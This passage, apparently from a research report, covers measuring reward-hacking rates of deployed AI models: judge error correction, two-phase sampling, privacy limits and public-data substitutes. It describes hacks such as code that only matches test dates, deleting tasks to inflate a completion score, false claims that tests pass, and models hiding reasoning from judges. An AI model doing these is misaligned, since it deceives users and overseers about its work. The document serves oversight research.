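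Because risk varies so much between prompts, the precision of an estimated rate for real use depends more on how many prompts researchers sample than on how precisely they measure each one. Suppose a model hacks in 10% of attempts on 1% of prompts and never on the others, for an overall rate of 0.1%. With one run on each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.10 percentage points. If researchers knew the exact hacking probability for each of those prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.031 points. Single runs on about 10,000 prompts would achieve about the same precision, whereas 500 runs on each of the 1,000 prompts, even with importance sampling, would take 500,000 runs. A developer with plenty of logged prompts should therefore run each one once, and reserve repeated runs for the few prompts where a single hack would do serious harm.

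## Labelling sampled tasks that have no answer key

The sampling methods above work only if someone can tell whether a sampled session contains a hack. Benchmark designers can often find out by keeping some tests hidden from the agent. Tasks from real use are more realistic but rarely come with hidden tests, so researchers give a judge the transcript (the record of messages, commands and outputs) and ask whether the model hacked. The resulting labels are less reliable than those based on hidden tests.

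Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a test on 40 agent runs in which a judge saw the task, the transcript and the benchmark's verdict, but no records from the machine that ran the agent. The judge flagged 35% of the hacks and 62.5% of the honest runs. The grading program's source code would have shown which tricks could affect the score, and the outcome record would have shown whether one did.

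### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

*Sensitivity* is the share of hacked sessions that the judge flags. *Specificity* is the share of honest sessions that it leaves unflagged. If the true hacking rate is *r*, then

measured rate = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*).

The first term counts the hacks that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for *r* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language-model judges:

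true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose 0.2% of 100,000 sessions contain a hack, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. It flags 160 of the 200 sessions with a hack and 499 of the 99,800 without one. The measured rate is 0.66%, more than three times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flags are false alarms.

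With the correct sensitivity and specificity, the formula converts 0.66% back to 0.20%. If researchers assume a specificity of 99.4%, it gives 0.07%, and at 99.3% it gives a negative rate. An error in sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 70% instead of 80% gives 0.23%.

To measure this specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 19,000 honest sessions. If they labelled that many sessions drawn at random from the log, they could estimate the hacking rate to within about 0.06 points without the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. At a true rate of 0.2% and a sensitivity of 80%, the judge's specificity would have to be slightly above 99.9% to meet this condition.

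The correction can also raise an estimate. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes a judge of job recommendations whose measured rate rose from 56.4% to 66.6% after correction, because missed cases outweighed false alarms. For the judge in the example above, the two errors balance when the true rate is about 2.4%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above. If the model hacks in 20% of sessions with impossible tasks, the judge reports 16.4%. This would distort comparisons between task types, since a hundredfold difference between 20% and 0.2% would look 25-fold.

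With too few human labels, the corrected figure can be meaningless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film dataset was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula also can't help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a deployed agent in which the judge flagged none of the 23 defects that people confirmed.

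### How well judges detect reward hacking

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 coding transcripts. A language model wrote them to cover 54 types of hack, and software engineers reviewed them. No hack appears in 249 of them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given several to compare.

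The scores that Deshpande and colleagues call detection rates are macro F1 scores. They combine the share of hacks that the judge finds with the share of its labels that are correct, averaged over hacked and honest transcripts. They are not sensitivities, so they can't go into the Rogan–Gladen formula. A single score also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. For example, every transcript that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged contained a hack, but it missed many other hacks.

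Judges often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the work. In real use, this error would lead judges to miss hacks that fool people. Adding more judges may not help much, since the three best models gave the same answer on 90.9% of transcripts and so probably make many of the same mistakes.

Newer results are better. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on about 5,000 examples from six public datasets, including TRACE. The two best judges with full results were right more than 93% of the time and flagged 2.2% and 3.5% of honest examples. But the share of hacks that the four strongest judges caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on TRACE and MALT, the two datasets in which agents use tools over many turns. An estimate of the overall rate also depends most on good labels for long agent sessions like these.

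Accuracy on test sets like these, where hacks are common, is a poor guide to how well a judge works when hacks are rare. In the log of 100,000 sessions, a false-alarm rate of 2.2% would produce about 2,200 false alarms. Even if the judge caught all 200 hacks, only about 8% of its flags would be right. A judge that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate. The coding judges in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) would produce even more false alarms, since they flagged between 3.5% and 11.1% of honest answers.

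Specificity may also change between a test set and real use, because the honest sessions differ. The honest transcripts in TRACE are deliberately hard to recognise as honest, so a judge might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary work. But real logs contain many honest failures, which can look a lot like hacks.

To study this problem, Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent sees a score, which is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. One agent might work through six orders, get three wrong by mistake and mark all six complete. Another might match three correctly, mark them complete and delete the other three from the list. Both score 100% with only three orders matched correctly, but the second agent has manipulated the score and the first has not.

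A small agent's 60 runs included 14 attempts to manipulate the score and 35 honest failures. With one prompt, an equally small judge caught 4 of the attempts and flagged none of the honest failures. With another prompt, it caught 13 attempts but also flagged 20 honest failures. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure. One false alarm in 35 honest failures is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 15%.

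The stronger judge flagged none of 25 runs in which the agent added easy extra orders to raise the share of orders completed, a trick that the judge's prompt did not name. In earlier runs of the same kind, however, it had usually described the agent's actions correctly. A judge's measured sensitivity to known hacks may therefore be much higher than its sensitivity to new ones.

Recent frontier models are also unreliable at locating hacks within a transcript. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found on average 69% of the hacking commands in each research agent's transcript, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were hacks.

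### Two-phase sampling

In *two-phase sampling*, the judge labels every session, and people then label a chosen subset. If people check every flagged session, they remove the false alarms, so nobody has to know the judge's specificity to a tenth of a percentage point.

People also have to label some unflagged sessions, a step many detection systems skip. In *FrogNano* (2026), for example, simple rules flag suspicious runs, and a judge is then told to discard the false positives. This makes the list of hacks more trustworthy but gives no information about hacks the rules missed. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that its own results can't be used to estimate sensitivity because reviewers verified only the positive cases.

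Suppose people can label 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions. They check all 659 flagged sessions, find 160 hacks, and then label a random sample of 1,341 unflagged sessions. The judge missed 40 hacks among the 99,341 unflagged sessions, so the sample has about a 58% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the estimate is 0.16%, and the upper limit from the rule of three is about 0.38%. If it contains one, that session represents 74 unflagged sessions, which raises the estimate to 0.23%.

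### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) also combines a judge's labels with a smaller set of human ones. In its basic form,

estimated rate = judge's rate over all sessions + average of (human label − judge label) over the sessions that people labelled,

where a label is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise. In a random sample of 2,000 sessions, people would find about 4 hacks and the judge would flag about 13. The average difference is −0.46 percentage points, which brings the judge's 0.66% down to 0.20%.

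The estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the judge is, because the human labels measure the judge's error in the same log. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that is close to 1 for a good judge and shrinks towards 0 for a poor one.

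The table compares ways to use 2,000 human labels in the example, where the true rate is 0.2%.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.20 |
| PPI, basic form | 0.16 |
| Human labels on a random sample, no judge | 0.10 |
| PPI++ on a random sample | 0.09 |
| People check all 659 flags and 1,341 other sessions | 0.05 |

Basic PPI gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge, because false alarms outnumber hacks and add more noise than information. PPI++ gives the judge a weight of about 0.24 and gains little precision. Most of the improvement comes from choosing which sessions people label.

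For more common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends sorting the responses into ten groups by judge score and sampling each group in proportion to its size. After that, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Unequal sampling sometimes helped more, but it increased the error when the judge was confident and people's labels still varied. For rare hacks, proportional sampling would put only about 13 of the 2,000 human labels on flagged sessions and would be no more precise than PPI++.

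PPI's confidence intervals are valid for large samples, and a sample with only four hacks does not count as large. Intervals can also be too narrow when early labels determine which sessions people label next. In one set of experiments by Liu and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

PPI needs a random sample of the log, or one with known inclusion probabilities. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction can use a calibration set with a much higher proportion of hacks than the log, provided the judge correctly identifies the same share of hacks in both, and the same share of honest sessions. That is a strong assumption if the hacks in the calibration set are obvious ones from a benchmark.

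### Judges whose errors differ by task type

A judge may be reliable on short chats and poor on long agent sessions. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of a judge that grades answers to unambiguous questions well but answers to open-ended ones poorly. They therefore correct each type of task separately. If *W*<sub>h</sub> is the share of sessions in group *h*, *j*<sub>h</sub> is the judge's rate there, and *d*<sub>h</sub> is the average of human label minus judge label, then in the basic form

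overall rate = *W*<sub>1</sub>(*j*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *W*<sub>k</sub>(*j*<sub>k</sub> + *d*<sub>k</sub>).

The full method also weights the judge separately in each group, with more weight where the judge is more informative. In large samples, the estimate is at least as precise as the one from PPI++ without groups.

In a simulation from Glide's *Stratified data*, a guide to a statistics library, a judge labels 4,400 conversations from three regions for fabricated answers, and people label 400. The true rate is 8.4%, but the judge's labels alone give an estimate of 3.9%. Human labels alone give 7.0%, with an interval from 4.5% to 9.5%. The stratified method narrows the interval to between 5.0% and 9.0%, about as much as 200 extra human labels would.

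When hacks are rare, researchers are limited in how many groups they can divide their labels into. If 0.2% of tasks contain a hack and researchers spread 2,000 labels evenly over ten groups, each group will contain 0.4 hacks on average. They may have to merge task types on which the judge makes similar errors.

### When judge errors cancel between models

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, subtracting one measured rate from the other removes most of the effect of false alarms:

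measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference.

When the true rate halves from 0.2% to 0.1%, the rate measured with the judge from the example falls only from 0.66% to 0.58%, a reduction of 12%.

The judge would also report 0.58% if the new model hacked as often as the old one but the judge caught only 40% of its hacks instead of 80%. This could happen if the new model writes down less of its reasoning, which might also be why GPT-6 Astra's severe flags fell. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may also skip important reasoning steps or learn to hide their intent. The judge's error rates can change when the transcripts change, even if its prompt is frozen.

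Differences in false alarm rates between models can distort the comparison even more. If the new model fails honestly more often and the judge's specificity falls from 99.5% to 99.4%, the measured rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to hide a halving of the true rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real case in which judge errors reversed a comparison between two models. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly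 put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model and the difference between the two models. A large difference suggests that one correction shouldn't be used for both, but a small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

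Mozer shows that pooling human labels from two groups into a single PPI correction leaves a bias equal to the difference between the judge's average errors in those groups, however many labels people provide. Researchers therefore need human labels from both models' sessions and a separate correction for each model.

People can also make the same mistakes as the judge. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and seeing a verdict tends to pull people's answers towards it. Researchers can hide the verdict and mix flagged and unflagged sessions from both models in random order. But if a model leaves no sign of a hack in its transcript, people who read only the transcript will miss it too. They need evidence that the judge did not have, such as the changed files, the machine's log of commands or the result of running the code on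 new inputs.

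## Traffic that cannot be sampled

A sample can describe only the sessions that could have been selected for it. Some sessions can't be selected because the company has deleted the record or isn't allowed to study it. Others haven't happened yet, because the product is new, the work is done at another time of year, or the model isn't good enough for people to use it for that work. Better privacy technology can let researchers study some past sessions, but it can't show them how people will use a model in future.

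### What OpenAI's ChatGPT sample left out

Williams and colleagues left out traffic from users who had opted out of sharing their data, OpenAI's own employees, Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT doesn't keep in the user's history), ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, through which other companies build the models into their software. They also left out conversations with attached files because their software couldn't yet process them. They caution that their rates mainly describe the remaining traffic.

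OpenAI hasn't published comparable rates for the excluded groups, so the directions below are guesses based on which tasks give a model an opportunity or incentive to hack.

| Excluded traffic | Likely effect of including it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Higher rate | Long tasks, with tests and files that the agent can edit |
| Conversations with attachments | Higher rate | The model can claim to have read a long file that the user won't reread |
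| ChatGPT Enterprise | Probably higher | More long work tasks |
| API | Unclear | Includes both agents and huge numbers of short, routine requests |
| Users who opted out | Unclear, perhaps higher | May do more confidential professional work |
| Temporary Chats | Perhaps lower | Probably more one-off questions |
| Employees | Unclear, but small | Heavy use of agents, but few people |

The published rates are therefore probably too low for OpenAI's products as a whole, if each session or task counts once. They could be too high as estimates of the rate per request, because a company that sorts a million emails a day through the API adds a million requests with little opportunity for hacking. Including that traffic could lower the rate even as the number of hacks rises.

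### Data terms for business customers

OpenAI, Anthropic (*API and data retention*) and Google Cloud (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*) all promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission. OpenAI has applied this rule to its API since March 2023. Measuring a hacking rate isn't training, but the developers keep most of these logs for a narrow purpose, usually to detect abuse by customers. It is doubtful whether that purpose covers a study of the model's own misbehaviour.

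By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for its API, with exceptions such as legal requirements. For most Gemini models, Google logs prompts only if an automatic classifier detects suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Such a log can't serve as a sampling frame for ordinary use because it leaves out sessions the classifier doesn't flag.

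Under a *zero data retention* agreement, the developer stores no prompts or responses once it has answered a request. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this to customers they approve. To get zero data retention on Google Cloud, customers have to avoid or switch off several features, including a cache that holds data for up to 24 hours.

Retention rules are stricter for the newest models. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors, unless it agrees otherwise or the customer uses an approved alternative. On its platform, Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for these models and OpenAI's GPT Astra models for up to 30 days, solely to monitor for abuse. Some customers can get an exemption. Much of the hardest agent work therefore now leaves a record, but researchers may still have no right to sample it.

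Which data are available can also depend on whether users pay. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed Google to use prompts from unpaid use to improve its products, but not prompts from paid use. A sample drawn under those terms would probably contain too many trials and hobby projects.

Data-retention terms also change quickly. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* contrasted the two companies' policies, and Anthropic has since introduced a way for customers to hold the data themselves. Such changes can look like changes in a model's behavior. Suppose business customers account for a fifth of the logged sessions, and the model hacks in 1% of their sessions and 0.125% of all others. The overall rate is 0.3%. If the business customers all switch to zero retention, the measured rate drops to 0.125%, although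 the model's behavior has not changed.

### Removing names, code and files

The simplest way to protect users is to remove identifying details before anyone studies the conversations. Williams and colleagues used software to remove account identifiers and other identifying information. Without account identifiers, it is harder to correct for clustering, because researchers can't tell whether 400 sessions came from 400 people or from one. Replacing each account identifier with a random code would solve this problem, but it would also link all of a person's sessions, which makes it easier to work out who that person is.

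Removing details from the text can hide a hack. The agent described earlier was asked for a date-conversion function and wrote one that recognises only the five test dates. Privacy filters often treat dates as personal information. If a filter replaces every date with the same placeholder, a judge can no longer see that the dates in the function match those in the tests. Consistent placeholders, such as "date 1" wherever a particular date appears, would preserve the match, but nobody could run the function on new dates to check whether it works.

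Deleting all code and file contents does more damage. The remaining record might contain only a request for a function, a note that the agent edited two files, and a final message that all tests pass. An honest session can leave the same record, since programmers often ask agents to update tests. The missing evidence also changes which hacks researchers find. Suppose a model alters or games tests in 0.2% of sessions and makes false claims in another 0.1%, and a judge normally catches 80% of each kind. The judge detects hacks in 0.24% of sessions. If it catches only 20% of the first kind once the code is deleted, it detects hacks in 0.12% of sessions, and false claims rise from a third of the detected hacks to two thirds. Deletion also interferes with replay, since missing files can make a solvable task impossible.

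A safer order is to run the judge on the full session and delete the contents afterwards. Software can also record specific facts before the deletion, such as whether the agent removed a test or whether the final code contains the expected answers. These facts take up little space and reveal little about the user, but researchers have to choose them in advance and can't check later for a kind of hack they hadn't thought of.

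### Summaries and counts without human readers

Another approach is to let software read the raw conversations and show people only the results. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. A language model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and writes a summary without private details. The system converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses these lists to group similar summaries into clusters. A model describes what the conversations in each cluster have in common. Analysts see only clusters above a minimum size, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

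Researchers could record a judge's verdict on reward hacking as one more feature of each conversation. Because the judge would read the full text, the estimate of the overall rate need not be less accurate. But if people aren't allowed to read the raw sessions, researchers can't measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on them, so they can't correct for its errors.

The clusters are less useful for finding new kinds of hack. Suppose a million sessions contain 50 cases of an unknown hack, and the system groups sessions by topic into clusters of about 150. If the cases involve many topics, most will be the only case in their cluster, and the cluster's description won't mention them because it covers only what the sessions have in common. A summary such as "the assistant fixed a bug and the tests passed" may also repeat the model's false claim.

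Clio's privacy also depends on a language model following instructions to leave out personal details. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, replace this with a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*. Let *x* and *x*′ be two logs that differ by one conversation, and let *M* be the randomised program that produces the summaries. For every set of possible outputs *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*.

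When *ε* and *δ* are small, the output is almost equally likely with or without any one conversation, so it reveals little about that conversation.

Urania groups the conversations with a clustering method that adds random noise, then adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters that appear too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common keywords. A language model then writes the summary from those keywords alone.

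When Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries of a public dataset with those of a simplified version of Clio, they found that the noise removed most of the detail. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the topics. At the strongest, it produced about 300 clusters and covered 8%. Even at that setting, the values of *ε* for the separate steps add up to 5, so one conversation could change the probability of an output by a factor of about 150. The researchers suspect that the method systematically drops certain types of conversation but couldn't determine which, though rare types are the most likely to disappear.

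A single count needs far less noise than a set of summaries. Suppose a judge finds 300 hacks in 100,000 sessions. Adding or removing one session changes this count by at most 1, so with *ε* = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The sampling error is about 17, so the noise has a negligible effect on accuracy. But if researchers split the sessions into 500 task types, the average count per type is 0.6, which is smaller than the noise.

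Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a person has written. If a person can contribute up to 20 sessions, protecting all of them requires about 20 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of 28. Researchers would also have to discard sessions from anyone with more than 20, and these heavy users may give the model its longest tasks.

Developers could instead train a model on the logs with differential privacy and have it write synthetic conversations. Outsiders could then read them, replay them and check the judge's labels. But noise strong enough to hide individual conversations also tends to remove unusual requests from the synthetic ones. Synthetic coding tasks would be especially hard to generate correctly, because a small mismatch between an invented program and its invented tests can make the task impossible. The estimated rate of reward hacking would then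 partly reflect the generator's errors.

### Measurement inside the customer's systems

A developer can also send its measuring software to the data. OpenAI and Anthropic have designed systems that could allow this, although they designed them mainly to detect serious misuse.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they raise an alert, the customer receives all of it, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. One risk OpenAI mentions, an agent that carries on after the user tells it to stop, is fairly close to reward hacking.

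Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement. Software analyses recent traffic in the customer's own cloud account for signs of problems such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberweapons. The flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

Alerts alone don't give a rate, because they leave out any hacks in unflagged sessions. To estimate a reward hacking rate, a developer and its customers could instead proceed as follows:

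1. The developer gives every participating customer the same sampling program and the same judge, with a frozen prompt.
2. The program draws sessions at random from the customer's records, and the judge labels them.
3. The customer's staff check all the flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest.
4. The customer reports only its number of sessions and its estimated number of hacks.
5. The developer adds up both numbers across customers and divides.

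The third step suits the many Anthropic customers who have told the company they want their own trained staff to review flagged material. Some may also have records that go back further than those the developer can use. Anthropic's compliance system for business customers, for example, stores transcripts from Claude Code and Cowork sessions on users' computers for six years by default.

This design keeps the evidence intact, since the judge and the reviewers can see the code. Its main weakness is that the developer can't check the labels. One bank's staff might count a shortcut as a hack while another's accept it, and a software company that sells an agent built on the model may prefer to find few hacks. Shared written rules and practice transcripts would help. Customers that agree to take part may also differ from those that refuse.

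Even without the customer's help, a developer could label each session as it happens and keep only the label. Anthropic says it already does something similar to enforce its usage policy, keeping the results of its safety classifiers under zero retention agreements. If the contracts allowed it, a developer could label nearly all traffic for reward hacking this way. But because the sessions themselves would not be kept, nobody could later check a label or apply a better judge.

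### Uses that are not in any log yet

Even if a company is allowed to study every session, future use can differ from past use. Williams and colleagues say the possible causes include new applications, new tools from other companies, world events and the seasons.

A new tool can matter more than its share of use suggests, because it may make a new kind of hack possible. A model couldn't pass off arithmetic as a web search before it had a browser, so sampling older sessions would not have revealed this behaviour. Suppose models currently hack in 0.3% of sessions. If a new tool is then used in 2% of sessions, and models hack in 10% of those, the overall rate rises to 0.49%.

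Seasonal change is easier to handle, because the same season has usually occurred before. Researchers can estimate the overall hacking rate by combining the mix of tasks from the same weeks of the previous year with the recent hacking rate for each type of task. The correction will often be small. If schoolwork rises from 10% to 20% of sessions, and the model hacks in 0.5% of schoolwork sessions and 0.28% of other sessions, the overall rate rises from 0.30% to 0.32%.

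When a better model attracts harder tasks, the old model's logs are less useful for forecasting how often the new one will reward hack. Researchers can give the hard tasks in those logs more weight, but the forecast may still be too low. People didn't give the old model tasks they knew it would fail, so the new model may get tasks harder than any in the logs.

A company launching its first product has no logs to sample. It can use tasks from a similar product or from public datasets, but a small trial gives more direct evidence. If the company offers the product to randomly chosen customers and finds no hacks in 5,000 randomly drawn sessions, the rate across the trial is probably below 0.06%. If it invites volunteers instead, the trial will mostly measure how often hacks occur among enthusiasts. New users tend to begin with simple requests, so the company should repeat the measurement once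 they start to rely on the product.

### Bounds for the missing traffic

If researchers can sample a share *c* of all sessions and find a hacking rate *r*, and the rate in the rest lies between *L* and *U*, then the overall rate lies between

*cr* + (1 − *c*)*L* and *cr* + (1 − *c*)*U*.

Suppose 60% of traffic can be sampled and the model hacks in 0.3% of it. If the rate in the rest could be anywhere from 0% to 3%, the overall rate is between 0.18% and 1.38%. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for surveys with missing answers.

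A larger sample would hardly narrow this range, because with 100,000 labelled sessions, sampling error widens it only to between 0.16% and 1.40%. A company that reported 0.3% with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points would be right about the sampled traffic but would greatly overstate how much it knew about its traffic as a whole.

The upper limit of 3% is an assumption. Without it, the missing sessions could all contain hacks, and the upper bound would be 40.2%. Researchers should therefore say where the limit comes from, for example the highest rate they have measured on similar work. They can often narrow the range by giving each part of the missing traffic its own limits:

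| Traffic | Share of sessions | Assumed or measured rate | Adds to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 60% | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Coding agents | 10% | 0.5% to 3% | 0.05% to 0.30% |
| Business chat | 20% | 0.2% to 0.8% | 0.04% to 0.16% |
| Opted-out users and temporary chats | 10% | 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.01% to 0.05% |
| All | 100% | | 0.28% to 0.69% |

Coding agents account for about 60% of the remaining uncertainty, so measuring even a few of their sessions would reduce it most. A developer can usually estimate each kind of use's share of traffic even when it can't read the content. OpenAI, for example, treats usage statistics and billing information separately from what customers write.

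Survey statisticians usually handle missing answers differently. If young people answer a survey less often than older people, the statisticians give each young respondent a larger weight. This *nonresponse adjustment* produces a single estimate instead of a range, but it assumes that young people who didn't answer resemble those who did.

Applied to AI traffic, the adjustment might weight sessions by task type. Suppose coding makes up 10% of the sampled sessions and 40% of the missing ones. In the sample, the model hacks in 2.1% of coding sessions and 0.1% of the rest, which gives the sample's overall rate of 0.3%. Applying these rates to the missing traffic gives an estimate of 0.90% there and 0.54% across all traffic. That is probably better than assuming the missing traffic has the same overall rate as the sample. But it still assumes that a bank's coding sessions contain hacks as often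 as those of ChatGPT users who share their data. If the true rate in the missing coding sessions is 5%, because the projects are larger and harder, the rate across all traffic is 1.00%.

This assumption is harder to defend for AI traffic than for many surveys. When only some young people answer a survey, researchers at least have data from part of that group. Contracts and product settings often remove whole groups of customers from the sample. Researchers then have to use rates from other customers, and they can't tell from the sample whether the rates are similar. The adjusted figure is still worth publishing as a best estimate, alongside the bounds and the assumptions behind both.

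Survey researchers have a better remedy. They randomly select some of the people who didn't answer and try much harder to reach them. A developer could similarly ask a random selection of the customers behind the missing 40% of traffic to run the measurement in their own systems. Suppose all of them agree and the results put the rate in this traffic between 0.5% and 1.1%. The range for the overall rate then narrows from 0.18–1.38% to 0.38–0.62%. If customers with half of this traffic would refuse, and the others have a rate of 0.8%, the overall range is 0.34–0.94%, because the rate in the refusers' traffic could still be anywhere from 0% to 3%.

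Missing traffic also limits comparisons between models. Suppose a new model lowers the rate in the sampled 60% of traffic from 0.3% to 0.2%. This reduces the overall rate by 0.06 percentage points if the rate in the missing 40% stays the same. An increase of 0.15 points in the missing 40% would cancel out the reduction. A developer that announces an improvement for all users therefore needs some reason to believe that the unseen rate didn't rise by that much.

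## Public conversations and coding sessions as a substitute for private logs

A developer that can't study some of its traffic can still study the rest, but academics, safety organisations and governments usually can't study any of it, because the conversations are private and the developer can't hand them over. For the same reason, no company can test its own model on a competitor's real traffic. Transluce's staff have agreed to work inside OpenAI for six weeks, but such access depends on the company's consent.

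Other outsiders need conversations that people have agreed to make public. Researchers have mainly tried WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and SWE-chat, a collection of sessions with coding agents. OpenAI has checked rates from WildChat against its private data, but nobody seems to have published a similar check for coding sessions.

### Who is in WildChat

Between April 2023 and May 2024, a research team offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and applications. In return, users agreed to let the team collect and publish their chats without their names. *WildChat* (2024) describes the resulting million conversations, which contain more than 2.5 million turns.

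People who accept such an offer may differ from those who don't, a problem survey researchers call *volunteer bias*. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later, larger version of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations but 3.5% of Copilot's. Programming made up 14.5% of WildChat's and 5.1% of Copilot's, and travel made up 0.6% and 3.2%. Overall, WildChat's mix of tasks was closest to that of Copilot's most active users. Part of the gap may come from Copilot, since people probably bring more quick lookups to a search engine's chatbot than to ChatGPT.

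A few heavy users also have a large influence on the data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that more than a third of over 500,000 English WildChat conversations involved generating fiction, and that heavy users dominated it. One person returned to the same story about a time-travelling news editor in more than 30 conversations.

It is less clear whether WildChat contains too many sensitive conversations or too few. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that WildChat's collection method might encourage people to bring sensitive or disallowed tasks, but people with confidential work have a good reason not to publish it. Both effects could lower the rate of reward hacking in the sample, because professional work often comes with a check that the AI could game, while requests for stories or disallowed content seldom do. The large share of programming conversations probably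 raises it.

### How closely WildChat matches real use

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 random WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. Each model wrote a new final reply, and a judge labelled it for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll compared the results with rates in ChatGPT traffic, estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

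Williams and colleagues report this comparison for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in the main paper on deployment simulation. The typical error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat conversations and 1.75 with recent private ones.

The companion post by Sheahan and Carroll gives somewhat different figures. Its typical error for the misalignment categories, for example, is 3.6, compared with 2.5 in the paper. Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the post's additional models, o3 and GPT-5.

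An error of 2.44 is surprisingly small for conversations that are two to three years old, but a simpler method may do better. If an outsider had assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the rates OpenAI published for GPT-5.2, the typical error across the 20 published categories would have been about 1.8. The comparison is rough because this figure covers one release and the WildChat figure covers three. Still, if a developer publishes its rates, its earlier rates may be a better guide than WildChat. WildChat may be more useful for studying developers that publish nothing, but nobody has tested its accuracy for them.

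WildChat was also a weak predictor of which of two models behaves better. Its predictions were correct in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

In the most encouraging result, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often when continuing WildChat conversations as it had in real use. The conversations were more than a year older than the model, so the behaviour came from GPT-5.1 rather than from text written by earlier models. Outsiders can therefore sometimes use old conversations to find a new model's own bad behaviour.

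### Larger errors for behaviours tied to agent work

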